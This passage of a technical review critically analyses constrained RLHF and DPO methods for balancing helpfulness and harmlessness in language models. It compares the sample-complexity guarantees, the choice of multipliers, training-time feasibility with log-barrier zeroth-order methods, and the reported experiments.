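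PD-DPO's guarantee is weaker. It contains four coverage terms, two for each reward. One measures how well the comparisons can be used to estimate the rewards of the optimal policy's responses, and the other does the same for the policies that the algorithm produces during training. The second term appears because PD-DPO is not pessimistic. The terms for the constraint reward also have a factor of Λ.

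The analysis treats the reward for each combination of prompt and response as a separate unknown, so the dimension in the bound is the number of combinations. People's judgements of one response help to estimate the reward for another only if the two are compared, directly or indirectly, on the same prompt. The 27,000 training pairs in the experiments contain up to 54,000 different responses, so there would be more unknown rewards than comparisons even if the policy never generated a new response. Any success on real text depends on the network's ability to generalise between similar responses, which the theorem does not describe.

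The coverage terms as written also do not shrink to zero. The bound measures the uncertainty of single responses rather than of differences between them, so it includes the prompt-dependent offset, which cannot be determined from comparisons. With A responses per prompt, each coverage term, including the factor that multiplies it, stays above the largest absolute reward divided by √A, however many comparisons the developer collects. For ten responses, that is about 32% of the largest absolute reward. Du and colleagues state that enough data with sufficient coverage makes the errors arbitrarily small. That may well be true of the algorithm, but proving it requires subtracting a vector common to all responses to a prompt, much as Zhu and colleagues do in the unconstrained case.

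### When the two approaches differ

A real language model can't represent a matching policy for every reward, and a real reward model can't represent a matching reward for every policy. A small made-up case shows what happens then. There are two equally common prompts, each with an answer and a refusal that the reference policy gives equally often. On the first prompt the answer is better by 3, on the second it is worse by 1, and β is 0.5. There is no constraint. Suppose that one of the networks cannot tell the two prompts apart, and that the number of comparisons is unlimited:

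| Network that cannot tell the prompts apart | Method | Answers to first prompt | Answers to second prompt | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both methods | 99.8% | 12% | 1.19 |
| Policy | Reward model, then policy | 88% | 88% | 0.72 |
| Policy | DPO | 71% | 71% | 0.67 |
| Reward model | Reward model, then policy | 71% | 71% | 0.67 |
| Reward model | DPO | 99.8% | 12% | 1.19 |

When the policy is too limited, the method with a reward model still learns both gaps correctly and finds the best policy available. DPO instead finds the policy that best predicts the judgments. It averages the choice probabilities of 95% and 27%, so it underestimates the large gap. When the reward model is the limited network, DPO does better because it doesn't use one.

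*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) studies the same contrast for unconstrained problems where rewards are linear in some features and policies are log-linear in possibly different ones. The error from using a reward model depends on the number of reward features, while DPO's error depends on the number of policy features. The reward model therefore has an advantage when the reward is simpler than the policy that maximises it, especially with few comparisons. Under the d/(βε) rule from unconstrained learning, a reward with 100 features would require about a hundredth of the comparisons that a policy with 10,000 features would. According to the paper, the gap between the two dimensions is likely to be larger in problems with several steps, where a policy has to account for the later consequences of each action.

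Under the paper's bounds, DPO overtakes the reward model when the two dimensions are equal and the sample is large. This result is less convincing now that Zhao, Ye and colleagues have proved a rate of 1/n for fitted rewards under a KL penalty, and DPO's apparent advantage may come from the analysis of the reward model rather than from the method. DPO's bound also gets worse when β is very small, so a developer who only cares about the reward cannot simply remove the penalty. With the best choice of β, DPO's bound depends on the number of comparisons in the same way as the reward model's, and which method does better again depends on the dimensions.

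The results favour DPO when no linear function equals the true reward. The reward-model method then has an additional error that stays constant as the dataset grows, while DPO's bound can still shrink if the developer adjusts β suitably. However, the analysis assumes that the log-linear class contains the optimal regularised policy, as in the last row of the table, so it does not show that DPO is robust to errors in general.

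With a constraint, limits on which policies a language model's parameters can represent also affect the multiplier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that methods which compute the multiplier once, before training, do not reach the optimum among the policies the model can represent.

The earlier mix of equal numbers of dangerous and harmless prompts illustrates this if the answer is more helpful by 1 on both. A policy that distinguishes the prompts may answer the dangerous one 80% of the time, and the right multiplier is 0.31. A policy that has to treat all prompts alike would, with that multiplier, answer 84% of the time and violate the constraint by 0.02. It needs a multiplier of 0.61 to meet the threshold. PeCAN and MoCAN would both still compute 0.31 because their formula for the dual function assumes an unrestricted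 policy, and more comparisons or reward-model calls would not correct the error.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use an iterative method. According to Du and colleagues, it repeats the dual approach over several rounds of training, and the analysis focuses on the gap from the restricted policy class, not on the error from learning rewards from comparisons. PD-DPO would also correct its multiplier in this setting, since it measures the costs of the policy it has trained. Its proofs do not cover restricted policy classes, and Du and colleagues name that extension as future work.

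### Memory saved and judgments saved

Du and colleagues also include SafeDPO (2025) in their experiments, which trains a single policy. As they describe it, SafeDPO takes the helpfulness comparisons, swaps winner and loser whenever the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, and then runs ordinary DPO. This rule has no multiplier, so the developer cannot aim for a particular threshold. In the two-response example, if every annotator labelled the answer unsafe and the refusal safe, the refusal would win every comparison, and training would push the policy towards always refusing. With the noisy labels that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the policy would answer 47% of the time and violate the constraint.

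The methods differ in what the developer has to train and in what people have to judge:

| Method | Models to train | Human judgments | Multiplier | Main weakness of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, policy | Comparisons on both criteria, safety labels | Adjusted during training | No guarantee |
| SACPO | Two policies | Comparisons or yes-or-no judgments | Chosen by the developer | Error in the multiplier |
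| PeCAN | Three policies | Comparisons on both criteria | Computed before the final training | True optimum must pass the fitted constraint |
| PD-DPO, as analysed | Two policies, one retrained every round | Comparisons on both criteria, new safety labels every round | Adjusted during training | Coverage, and one unknown per response |
| SafeDPO | One policy | Helpfulness comparisons, safety labels | None | No guarantee |

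SACPO and PD-DPO still need human comparisons on both criteria, as a reward model and a cost model would, even though they train two models instead of three.

PD-DPO needs less GPU memory than Safe RLHF. Du and colleagues trained it with fixed multipliers of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a single 96-gigabyte GPU, whereas Beaver-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF, required eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. A second version, PD-DPO-adaLag, starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and adjusts the multiplier for 20 training steps, which takes less than an hour on four GPUs. It estimates costs with an existing cost model instead of new safety labels. The human judgments used to build that cost model still count toward the data the method requires, even though its users do not have to collect them again.

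All the models compared derive from the same 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. The team trained PD-DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on held-out prompts from that dataset and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit common misconceptions. An existing reward model and cost model scored the responses, and GPT-4 separately judged the responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts.

| Compared with | Result for PD-DPO with a fixed multiplier on PKU-SafeRLHF |
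|---|---|
| Beaver-v3 | Worse |
| P-SACPO | Comparable |
| SACPO, PeCAN, SafeDPO | Better |

P-SACPO is a variant of SACPO that merges the weights of two models to balance the criteria. The first row holds for both kinds of evaluation, as do the other rows when λ = 3. On TruthfulQA, both versions of PD-DPO outscored all the other methods, including Beaver-v3.

These rankings are weak evidence about the methods. The SACPO model used β = 0.1 and β/λ = 0.025, so its multiplier λ was 4. PD-DPO with λ = 4 minimises the same function if the data and π_1 are the same, so differences between those two models must then come from training details, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the starting point. For SafeDPO, the team left out an extra round of supervised fine-tuning that its developers recommend. PeCAN trained only a small set of added weights. Beaver-v3 had reward models, but according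 to Huang and colleagues, Safe RLHF also used a much larger dataset, so Beaver-v3's lead does not show that reward models make better use of each judgment.

The GPT-4 scores show no clear trade-off between the two criteria, and more harmless models also tended to score higher on helpfulness. Du and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may consider safer responses more helpful because the test questions are sensitive.

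The results for PD-DPO-adaLag are also hard to reconcile. Du and colleagues report that adjusting the multiplier greatly improves on the model with λ = 2. Yet at their chosen cost limit of 1.495, PD-DPO-adaLag scores −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness. In another table, which uses the same scoring models and test set, the model with a fixed λ of 3 scores 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness. Raising the cost limit from 1.495 to 1.5 also raises the helpfulness score by 5.7 points, a surprisingly large effect for such a small change.

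One experiment does vary the number of human judgments. Du and colleagues trained π_1 on smaller and smaller parts of the helpfulness data, then ran PD-DPO with λ = 3 and all the harmlessness comparisons:

| Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| About 27,000 | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| About 2,700 | 11.51 | −0.02 |
| About 1,350 | 11.76 | −0.40 |
| About 270 | 12.12 | −0.69 |

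Using a hundredth of the helpfulness data lowers helpfulness by 0.83 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the higher-reward response about 70% of the time at that gap, so the loss is noticeable but modest for a total dataset almost half the size. Harmlessness rises by 1.5 points, probably because a poorly trained π_1 pulls the final policy less strongly towards helpfulness. Lowering λ until harmlessness returns to 10.6 might recover some of the lost helpfulness.

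This result fits the theoretical prediction that the target reward needs far fewer comparisons than the constraint reward, but it does not test that prediction because the team did not cut the harmlessness comparisons in the same way. The table gives no error bars, and the multiplier was fixed, so no constraint was enforced. The table also includes no method with separate reward models at the same dataset sizes, which would be needed to measure whether either approach requires fewer judgments in practice.

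## Keeping every policy feasible during training

Safe RLHF and PD-DPO adjust the multiplier as they train, so they can run policies that violate the constraint before they reach one that meets it. People have to read those policies' responses if the algorithm needs judgments of them, and users also see the responses if a company tunes the model on live conversations. Chen and colleagues therefore require training-time feasibility, which means that every policy the algorithm runs to collect data must meet the constraint, including slightly altered copies used only for measurement.

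A guarantee about the average over training doesn't give this. When the multiplier alternates between 0.63 and 2 in the two-response example, the policy's margin, E_π[r2] − b, is −0.28 and +0.28 in turn, which averages to zero. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead adds up only the violations. For policies π_1, π_2, … this total is

Σ_k max(0, b − E_π_k[r2]).

The total constraint violation grows by 0.28 every second round in the example, but keeping every policy feasible during training requires it to be zero. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives an intermediate guarantee: the share of rounds with a violation of at least ε shrinks to zero as training goes on.

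Even a feasible policy gives some bad answers, so exposure also depends on how many responses people read. A thousand responses from an infeasible policy that gives bad answers 68% of the time contain 680 bad answers, while ten thousand from a feasible policy that gives them 35% of the time contain 3,500. A method that stays feasible but needs many more judgments can therefore expose annotators to more harmful text. The feasibility requirement makes most sense when users see the policies during training.

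### A feasible start and a barrier

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, ZO-LBPG (zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient), starts from a policy known to beat every threshold by a positive margin. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* points out, a learner that knows nothing about the constraint can't find out that an action is unsafe without trying it.

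From this start, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters θ to increase

B(θ) = E[r1] + η · Σ_i log(margin_i),

with one logarithm for each of the m constraints. There is no KL penalty here, and η is the weight on the logarithms. Each logarithm falls to minus infinity as its margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier at the edge of the feasible region. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) had already analysed this approach for learners that observe rewards, in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*.

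In the two-response example without a KL penalty, a policy that answers with probability p has a target reward of p and a margin of 0.4 − p. The barrier objective p + η log(0.4 − p) is largest when the margin equals η. With η = 0.05, the policy answers 35% of the time, 5 percentage points below the constrained optimum. The barrier lowers the target reward slightly even when the algorithm solves the problem exactly, and η has to be of order ε for the policy to get within ε of the optimum.

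The gradient of B shows how this relates to the multiplier:

∇B = ∇E[r1] + Σ_i (η/margin_i) · ∇E[r2,i].

This is the gradient of the Lagrangian with η/margin in place of λ. The weight on the constraint is 0.17 at a margin of 0.3, too small to stop the policy from answering more, but it rises to 5 at a margin of 0.01, which pushes the policy back. By contrast, a primal-dual method raises λ only while the measured margin is negative, after the policy has violated the constraint.

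### Estimating margins and gradients

The algorithm can't observe the rewards, so it has to estimate each part of ∇B from human judgments. Every iteration has two phases.

In the first, the current policy generates N_c responses (or longer interactions), and M_c people label each one safe or unsafe on each constraint. The algorithm inverts the shares of "safe" labels with the tangent method, averages the resulting margins and subtracts a confidence width. This gives a lower bound on the policy's margin, which is used in η/margin. An underestimate makes the barrier push harder than necessary, which errs on the side of safety.

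In the second phase, the algorithm measures how rewards change when the parameters change. It picks a random direction v of length 1 in the space of the d parameters, moves θ a small distance μ along it, and generates a response from the altered policy. M people compare this response with one from the current policy, on helpfulness and on each constraint. Inverting the shares gives an estimated reward difference, and over N such pairs the gradient estimate is

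(d/μ) · average of (reward difference × v).

The difference is about μ times the slope along v, so dividing by μ recovers the slope. The factor d is needed because a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the gradient's squared length.

Dividing by a small μ also magnifies the noise. To limit this, Chen and colleagues generate both responses from the same random seed. Suppose the current policy answers when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.35, and the altered policy answers when it is below 0.36. If both use the same number, their responses differ in 1% of pairs. With separate numbers, they differ in 46%, almost always because of the random numbers rather than the change in the policy.

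So people would be comparing two identical texts in 99% of the pairs. The algorithm could set the differences for those pairs to zero without asking anyone, but the analysis still counts the judgments.

Each pair also gets its own direction v. Earlier methods of this type used one direction for all pairs in an iteration. This is right on average over many iterations but gives no information about the slope in any other direction, so an algorithm that has to certify each step can't rely on it.

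### A step that cannot cross the boundary

Let α be the lower bound on a margin, β an upper bound on how fast that margin changes along the proposed update, and M_V a bound on the curvature of the average rewards. A step of length u changes the margin by at most

uβ + M_V u²/2.

The algorithm limits the step size u to α/(√(M_V α) + 2β). This keeps the change to at most α/2, so one step can use up no more than half of the margin. With α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and M_V = 1, the largest permitted step is 0.076 and the margin falls by at most 0.041. A second limit on the step size ensures that the barrier objective rises.

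A margin that halves at every step stays positive but soon becomes too small to measure. The proof must therefore also show that the barrier pushes the policy away from the constraint boundary before this happens. Under a condition discussed below, the margins never drop below cη for some constant c. The algorithm keeps μ small enough that altering the policies reduces their margins by at most cη/2, so the altered policies are feasible too. These guarantees hold with high probability, provided that every estimate in the run is within its confidence width.

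### Deriving the number of judgments

The analysis requires the estimate of ∇B to be accurate to η/4. Consider one constraint's contribution, (η/α)·G, where α is the margin and G the gradient of the average constraint reward. Near the boundary α is of order η. An error in G is then multiplied by η/α, which is a constant, so G has to be accurate to order η. An error e in the margin changes the contribution by about

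η · G · e/α²,

which is of order e/η. For this to be below η/4, e has to be of order η².

With η = α = 0.05 and a gradient G of length 1, the permitted error in ∇B is 0.0125, and the margin has to be accurate to about 0.0006. In the two-response example, a standard error of that size requires averaging over 580,000 responses, even if the learner observes every reward exactly. The algorithm needs a new estimate at each iteration.

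The algorithm takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations, up to a logarithmic factor. The step size may be as small as order η, and the algorithm stops once the estimated gradient is below η/2. Until then, each step raises B by at least order η² times the length of ∇B. The analysis assumes gradient dominance, meaning that ∇B is always large at a feasible policy far from the optimum. Each iteration therefore removes a fraction of order η² of the remaining shortfall.

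Estimating the margins to accuracy ε² requires ε^(−4) responses. It also requires M_c of order ε^(−2), because inverting the labels introduces a bias of order 1/M_c. Estimating the gradients to accuracy ε requires reducing μ to order ε/d, because the slope changes over the distance μ. With shared seeds, the variance of one pair's estimate is of order d²/μ, or d³/ε, so N must be of order d³ε^(−3). The label bias in the gradients is multiplied by d/μ, so M must be of order d²ε^(−2).

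| | Margins | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy needed | ε² | ε |
| Responses or pairs per iteration | ε^(−4) | d³ε^(−3) |
| People per response or pair | ε^(−2) | d²ε^(−2) |
| Iterations | ε^(−2) | ε^(−2) |
| Total interactions | ε^(−6) | d³ε^(−5) |
| Total human judgments | ε^(−8) | d⁵ε^(−7) |

These rates depend on both design choices. If the algorithm clipped the shares instead of using tangents, the guarantee would require M_c of order ε^(−4) and a total of ε^(−10) labels. With separate seeds, the interaction count in the gradient column would be d⁴ε^(−6).

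Chen and colleagues stress that the leading terms don't depend on the number of parameters, d, but this is true only for very small ε. The ε^(−8) term exceeds the d⁵ε^(−7) term when ε is below 1/d⁵, which is about 0.00003 for eight parameters. With eight parameters and ε = 0.1, the ε^(−8) term is 10⁸, and the d⁵ε^(−7) term, which counts comparisons, is about 3 × 10¹¹, more than 3,000 times larger. For a modest fine-tuning adapter with a million parameters, d⁵ would be 10³⁰.

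The benefit of shared seeds is also smaller in the theorem than in the example. The bound on how often two paired responses differ is proportional to the number of possible actions. If an action is a whole response, that number is so large that the bound exceeds 100%.

### How much of the count is due to feasibility

Ni and Kamgarpour's method needs ε^(−6) interactions when the learner observes rewards, the same leading term as ZO-LBPG. ZO-LBPG needs more judgments than interactions by a factor of ε^(−2) because many people label each response. Chen and colleagues call this factor the "price of human feedback", but it comes from comparing two upper bounds, which doesn't show that the extra labels are necessary. The repeated labels only control the bias of the inversion. If M people label each response, an estimator with a bias of order 1/M² would need 1/ε people per response instead of 1/ε²,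 and a cost model that pools labels across responses might need fewer still.

The evidence that feasibility requires ε^(−6) samples is no stronger. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this figure with an earlier method that needs ε^(−4) samples to bring the average violation to zero, and attribute the difference to safe exploration. That explanation is hard to accept, because another method in their list of results needs ε^(−14) samples to guarantee only that the last policy is feasible, which is a weaker requirement. The methods make different assumptions, and their exponents seem to reflect the proof techniques at least as much as the safety requirement. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the extra samples are unavoidable, and name lower bounds as future work.

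A learner that observes rewards can do much better, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. If it knows a strictly safe policy, it can avoid all violations, with high probability, while its total loss of reward over K episodes grows only like √K. The average loss per episode is of order 1/√K, so a random mixture of the policies used, all of them feasible, is within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε² episodes.

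| Must meet the constraint | Feedback | Samples that suffice, by dependence on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Returned policy (*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*) | Observed rewards | ε^(−2) |
| Every policy run (Liu and colleagues) | Observed rewards | ε^(−2) |
| Every main policy during training (Ni and Kamgarpour) | Observed rewards | ε^(−6) |
| Every policy run, including altered copies (Chen and colleagues) | Comparisons and safety labels | ε^(−6) + d³ε^(−5) interactions, ε^(−8) + d⁵ε^(−7) judgments |

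The first two rows have the same rate, so keeping every policy feasible during training need not change the dependence on ε. However, Liu and colleagues estimate a model of the environment, which is practical for small problems but not for free text. Ni and Kamgarpour's method follows gradients and needs no such model.

Keeping every policy feasible during training may make learning harder when the slack is small. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) bounds the total loss for problems that are linear in known features. One term in the bound grows as the inverse square of the slack, which the paper calls unavoidable. Another grows as the inverse of the slack, which may or may not be avoidable. The paper has no formal lower bound for its setting, and it warns that bounds under different safety requirements are not directly comparable, even when the problems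 look alike.

### The premises

Needing a known feasible policy to start from is a real restriction. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a fine-tuned reference model that already meets every threshold. The original Alpaca-7B would be unlikely to qualify, since it gave harmful responses to more than half of the evaluation prompts in the experiments of Dai and colleagues. A policy that refuses nearly every prompt is feasible but makes a poor start, because it rarely generates other responses to learn from.

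Margins stay above cη under a constraint qualification, which requires that whenever some margins are small, there is a direction in parameter space along which all of them grow at a rate of at least ℓ. Ni and Kamgarpour show that without this condition, a policy's margin can shrink to order e^(−1/η), which is about two billionths for η = 0.05. The number of samples in their gradient estimate grows with the fourth power of the inverse margin, so no realistic number of samples would be enough at a margin that small.

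The condition is doubtful for language models because they choose tokens with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. With five equally common prompts like the one in the example, a policy that nearly always answers two and nearly always refuses the other three can lie just inside the 40% limit. Its probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, where changing the scores has almost no effect, so no direction improves the margin at a fixed rate.

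Gradient dominance has a similar weakness. It requires a condition on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a policy's probabilities respond to its parameters. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax policies fail this condition as they approach determinism, and propose keeping the parameters in a bounded region. Chen and colleagues allow all parameter values, but their proofs use both conditions only at policies the algorithm visits. The proofs may therefore cover a run that stays away from extreme policies, but nobody can check beforehand whether a run will do so.

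Several constraints make the guarantee far weaker. Chen and colleagues give the constant as

c = (3/2) · (ℓ/(18 m L_V))^m,

where L_V is the steepest possible slope of an average reward. In the best case, ℓ = L_V, c is 1/12 for one constraint and about 1/105,000 for three. The number of safety labels grows as c^(−8) once the effect on the number of iterations is included. That factor is about 4 × 10⁸ for one constraint and 10⁴⁰ for three.

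### Two experiments with simulated judges

The first experiment uses a random problem with six states, three actions and three constraints, which gives 18 parameters. Chen and colleagues start from the uniform policy, which has a value of 3.87, compared with 5.31 for the constrained optimum, and margins between 0.26 and 0.52. They compare ZO-LBPG with the zeroth-order method from *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which guarantees feasibility only on average. The low-noise runs use 64 simulated evaluators per question, and the high-noise runs use eight and smaller batches. Each run lasts 2,000 iterations, and the table covers ten random seeds.

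| Method | Noise | Main policies that violate a constraint | Lowest margin, main policies | Lowest margin, altered copies | Final shortfall in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | Low | 0% | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG | High | 0% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | Low | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | High | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |

ZO-LBPG closes about 60% of the initial gap to the optimum with low noise and 35% with high noise, while the primal-dual method closes 94% and 87%, partly by violating the constraints. The barrier explains little of the difference, since with η = 0.05 and three constraints it should add at most 0.15 to the shortfall from the optimum. The larger cause is that wide confidence intervals lead to short steps, and ZO-LBPG had not reached its stopping rule when the runs ended. Doubling the number of pairs reduced the low-noise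 shortfall from 0.58 to 0.48, and using separate seeds raised it to 0.65.

The theorem does not cover these runs. With the problem's discount factor of 0.85, its bound on the bias from 64 evaluators is about 1,200, although no total reward can exceed 6.7. With this bound, the lower bound on every margin would have been negative, and the algorithm could not have taken any steps. Chen and colleagues instead used about 2.5 measured standard errors, which omits the inversion bias. For the curvature M_V they used 0.5, which is five times the largest value they measured along the runs but far below the roughly 110 that the general formula gives. The result shows that the design works with sensible settings on a problem where the experimenters could measure the true curvature.

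The baseline's violations are not inevitable either. Its multiplier starts at zero, so the constraint has no effect at first, and it was tuned for feasibility on average. Under every setting tried, between 33% and 83% of policies were infeasible. But in a small gridworld, Ni and Kamgarpour kept a different primal-dual method feasible throughout by tuning its step sizes by hand. Chen and colleagues did not test the baseline with a raised threshold, which is the obvious simple alternative.

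The second experiment trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. It trains only eight parameters, which shift the model's internal activations along directions that separate safe from unsafe and more helpful from less helpful responses in the dataset. The hand-built feasible starting point has the safety shift switched on and a margin of 0.89. Existing reward and cost models supply scores between 0 and 5, and 256 simulated evaluators answer each question based on these scores.

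Over 300 iterations and three seeds, ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while its margin shrank to about 0.17. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had a negative estimated margin, and 31.3% were negative by more than two standard errors. Its feasible policies averaged 2.86. A developer who cares only about the final policy could pick one of those, so the helpfulness lost by staying feasible throughout training is closer to 0.12 than 0.20 here.

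None of the ZO-LBPG policies had a negative estimated margin. The lowest estimate was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a small violation somewhere is possible. But because this was the lowest of about 900 noisy estimates, the true margin at that point was probably higher.

Each run used about 157 million simulated judgments to set eight parameters. Human annotators would have cost between $18 million and $24 million, at one minute per judgment and the wages that Dai and colleagues paid. Anyone who uses the method at this scale will have to get the judgments from a safety model, as the experiment did, and the policies are then feasible only as measured by that model.
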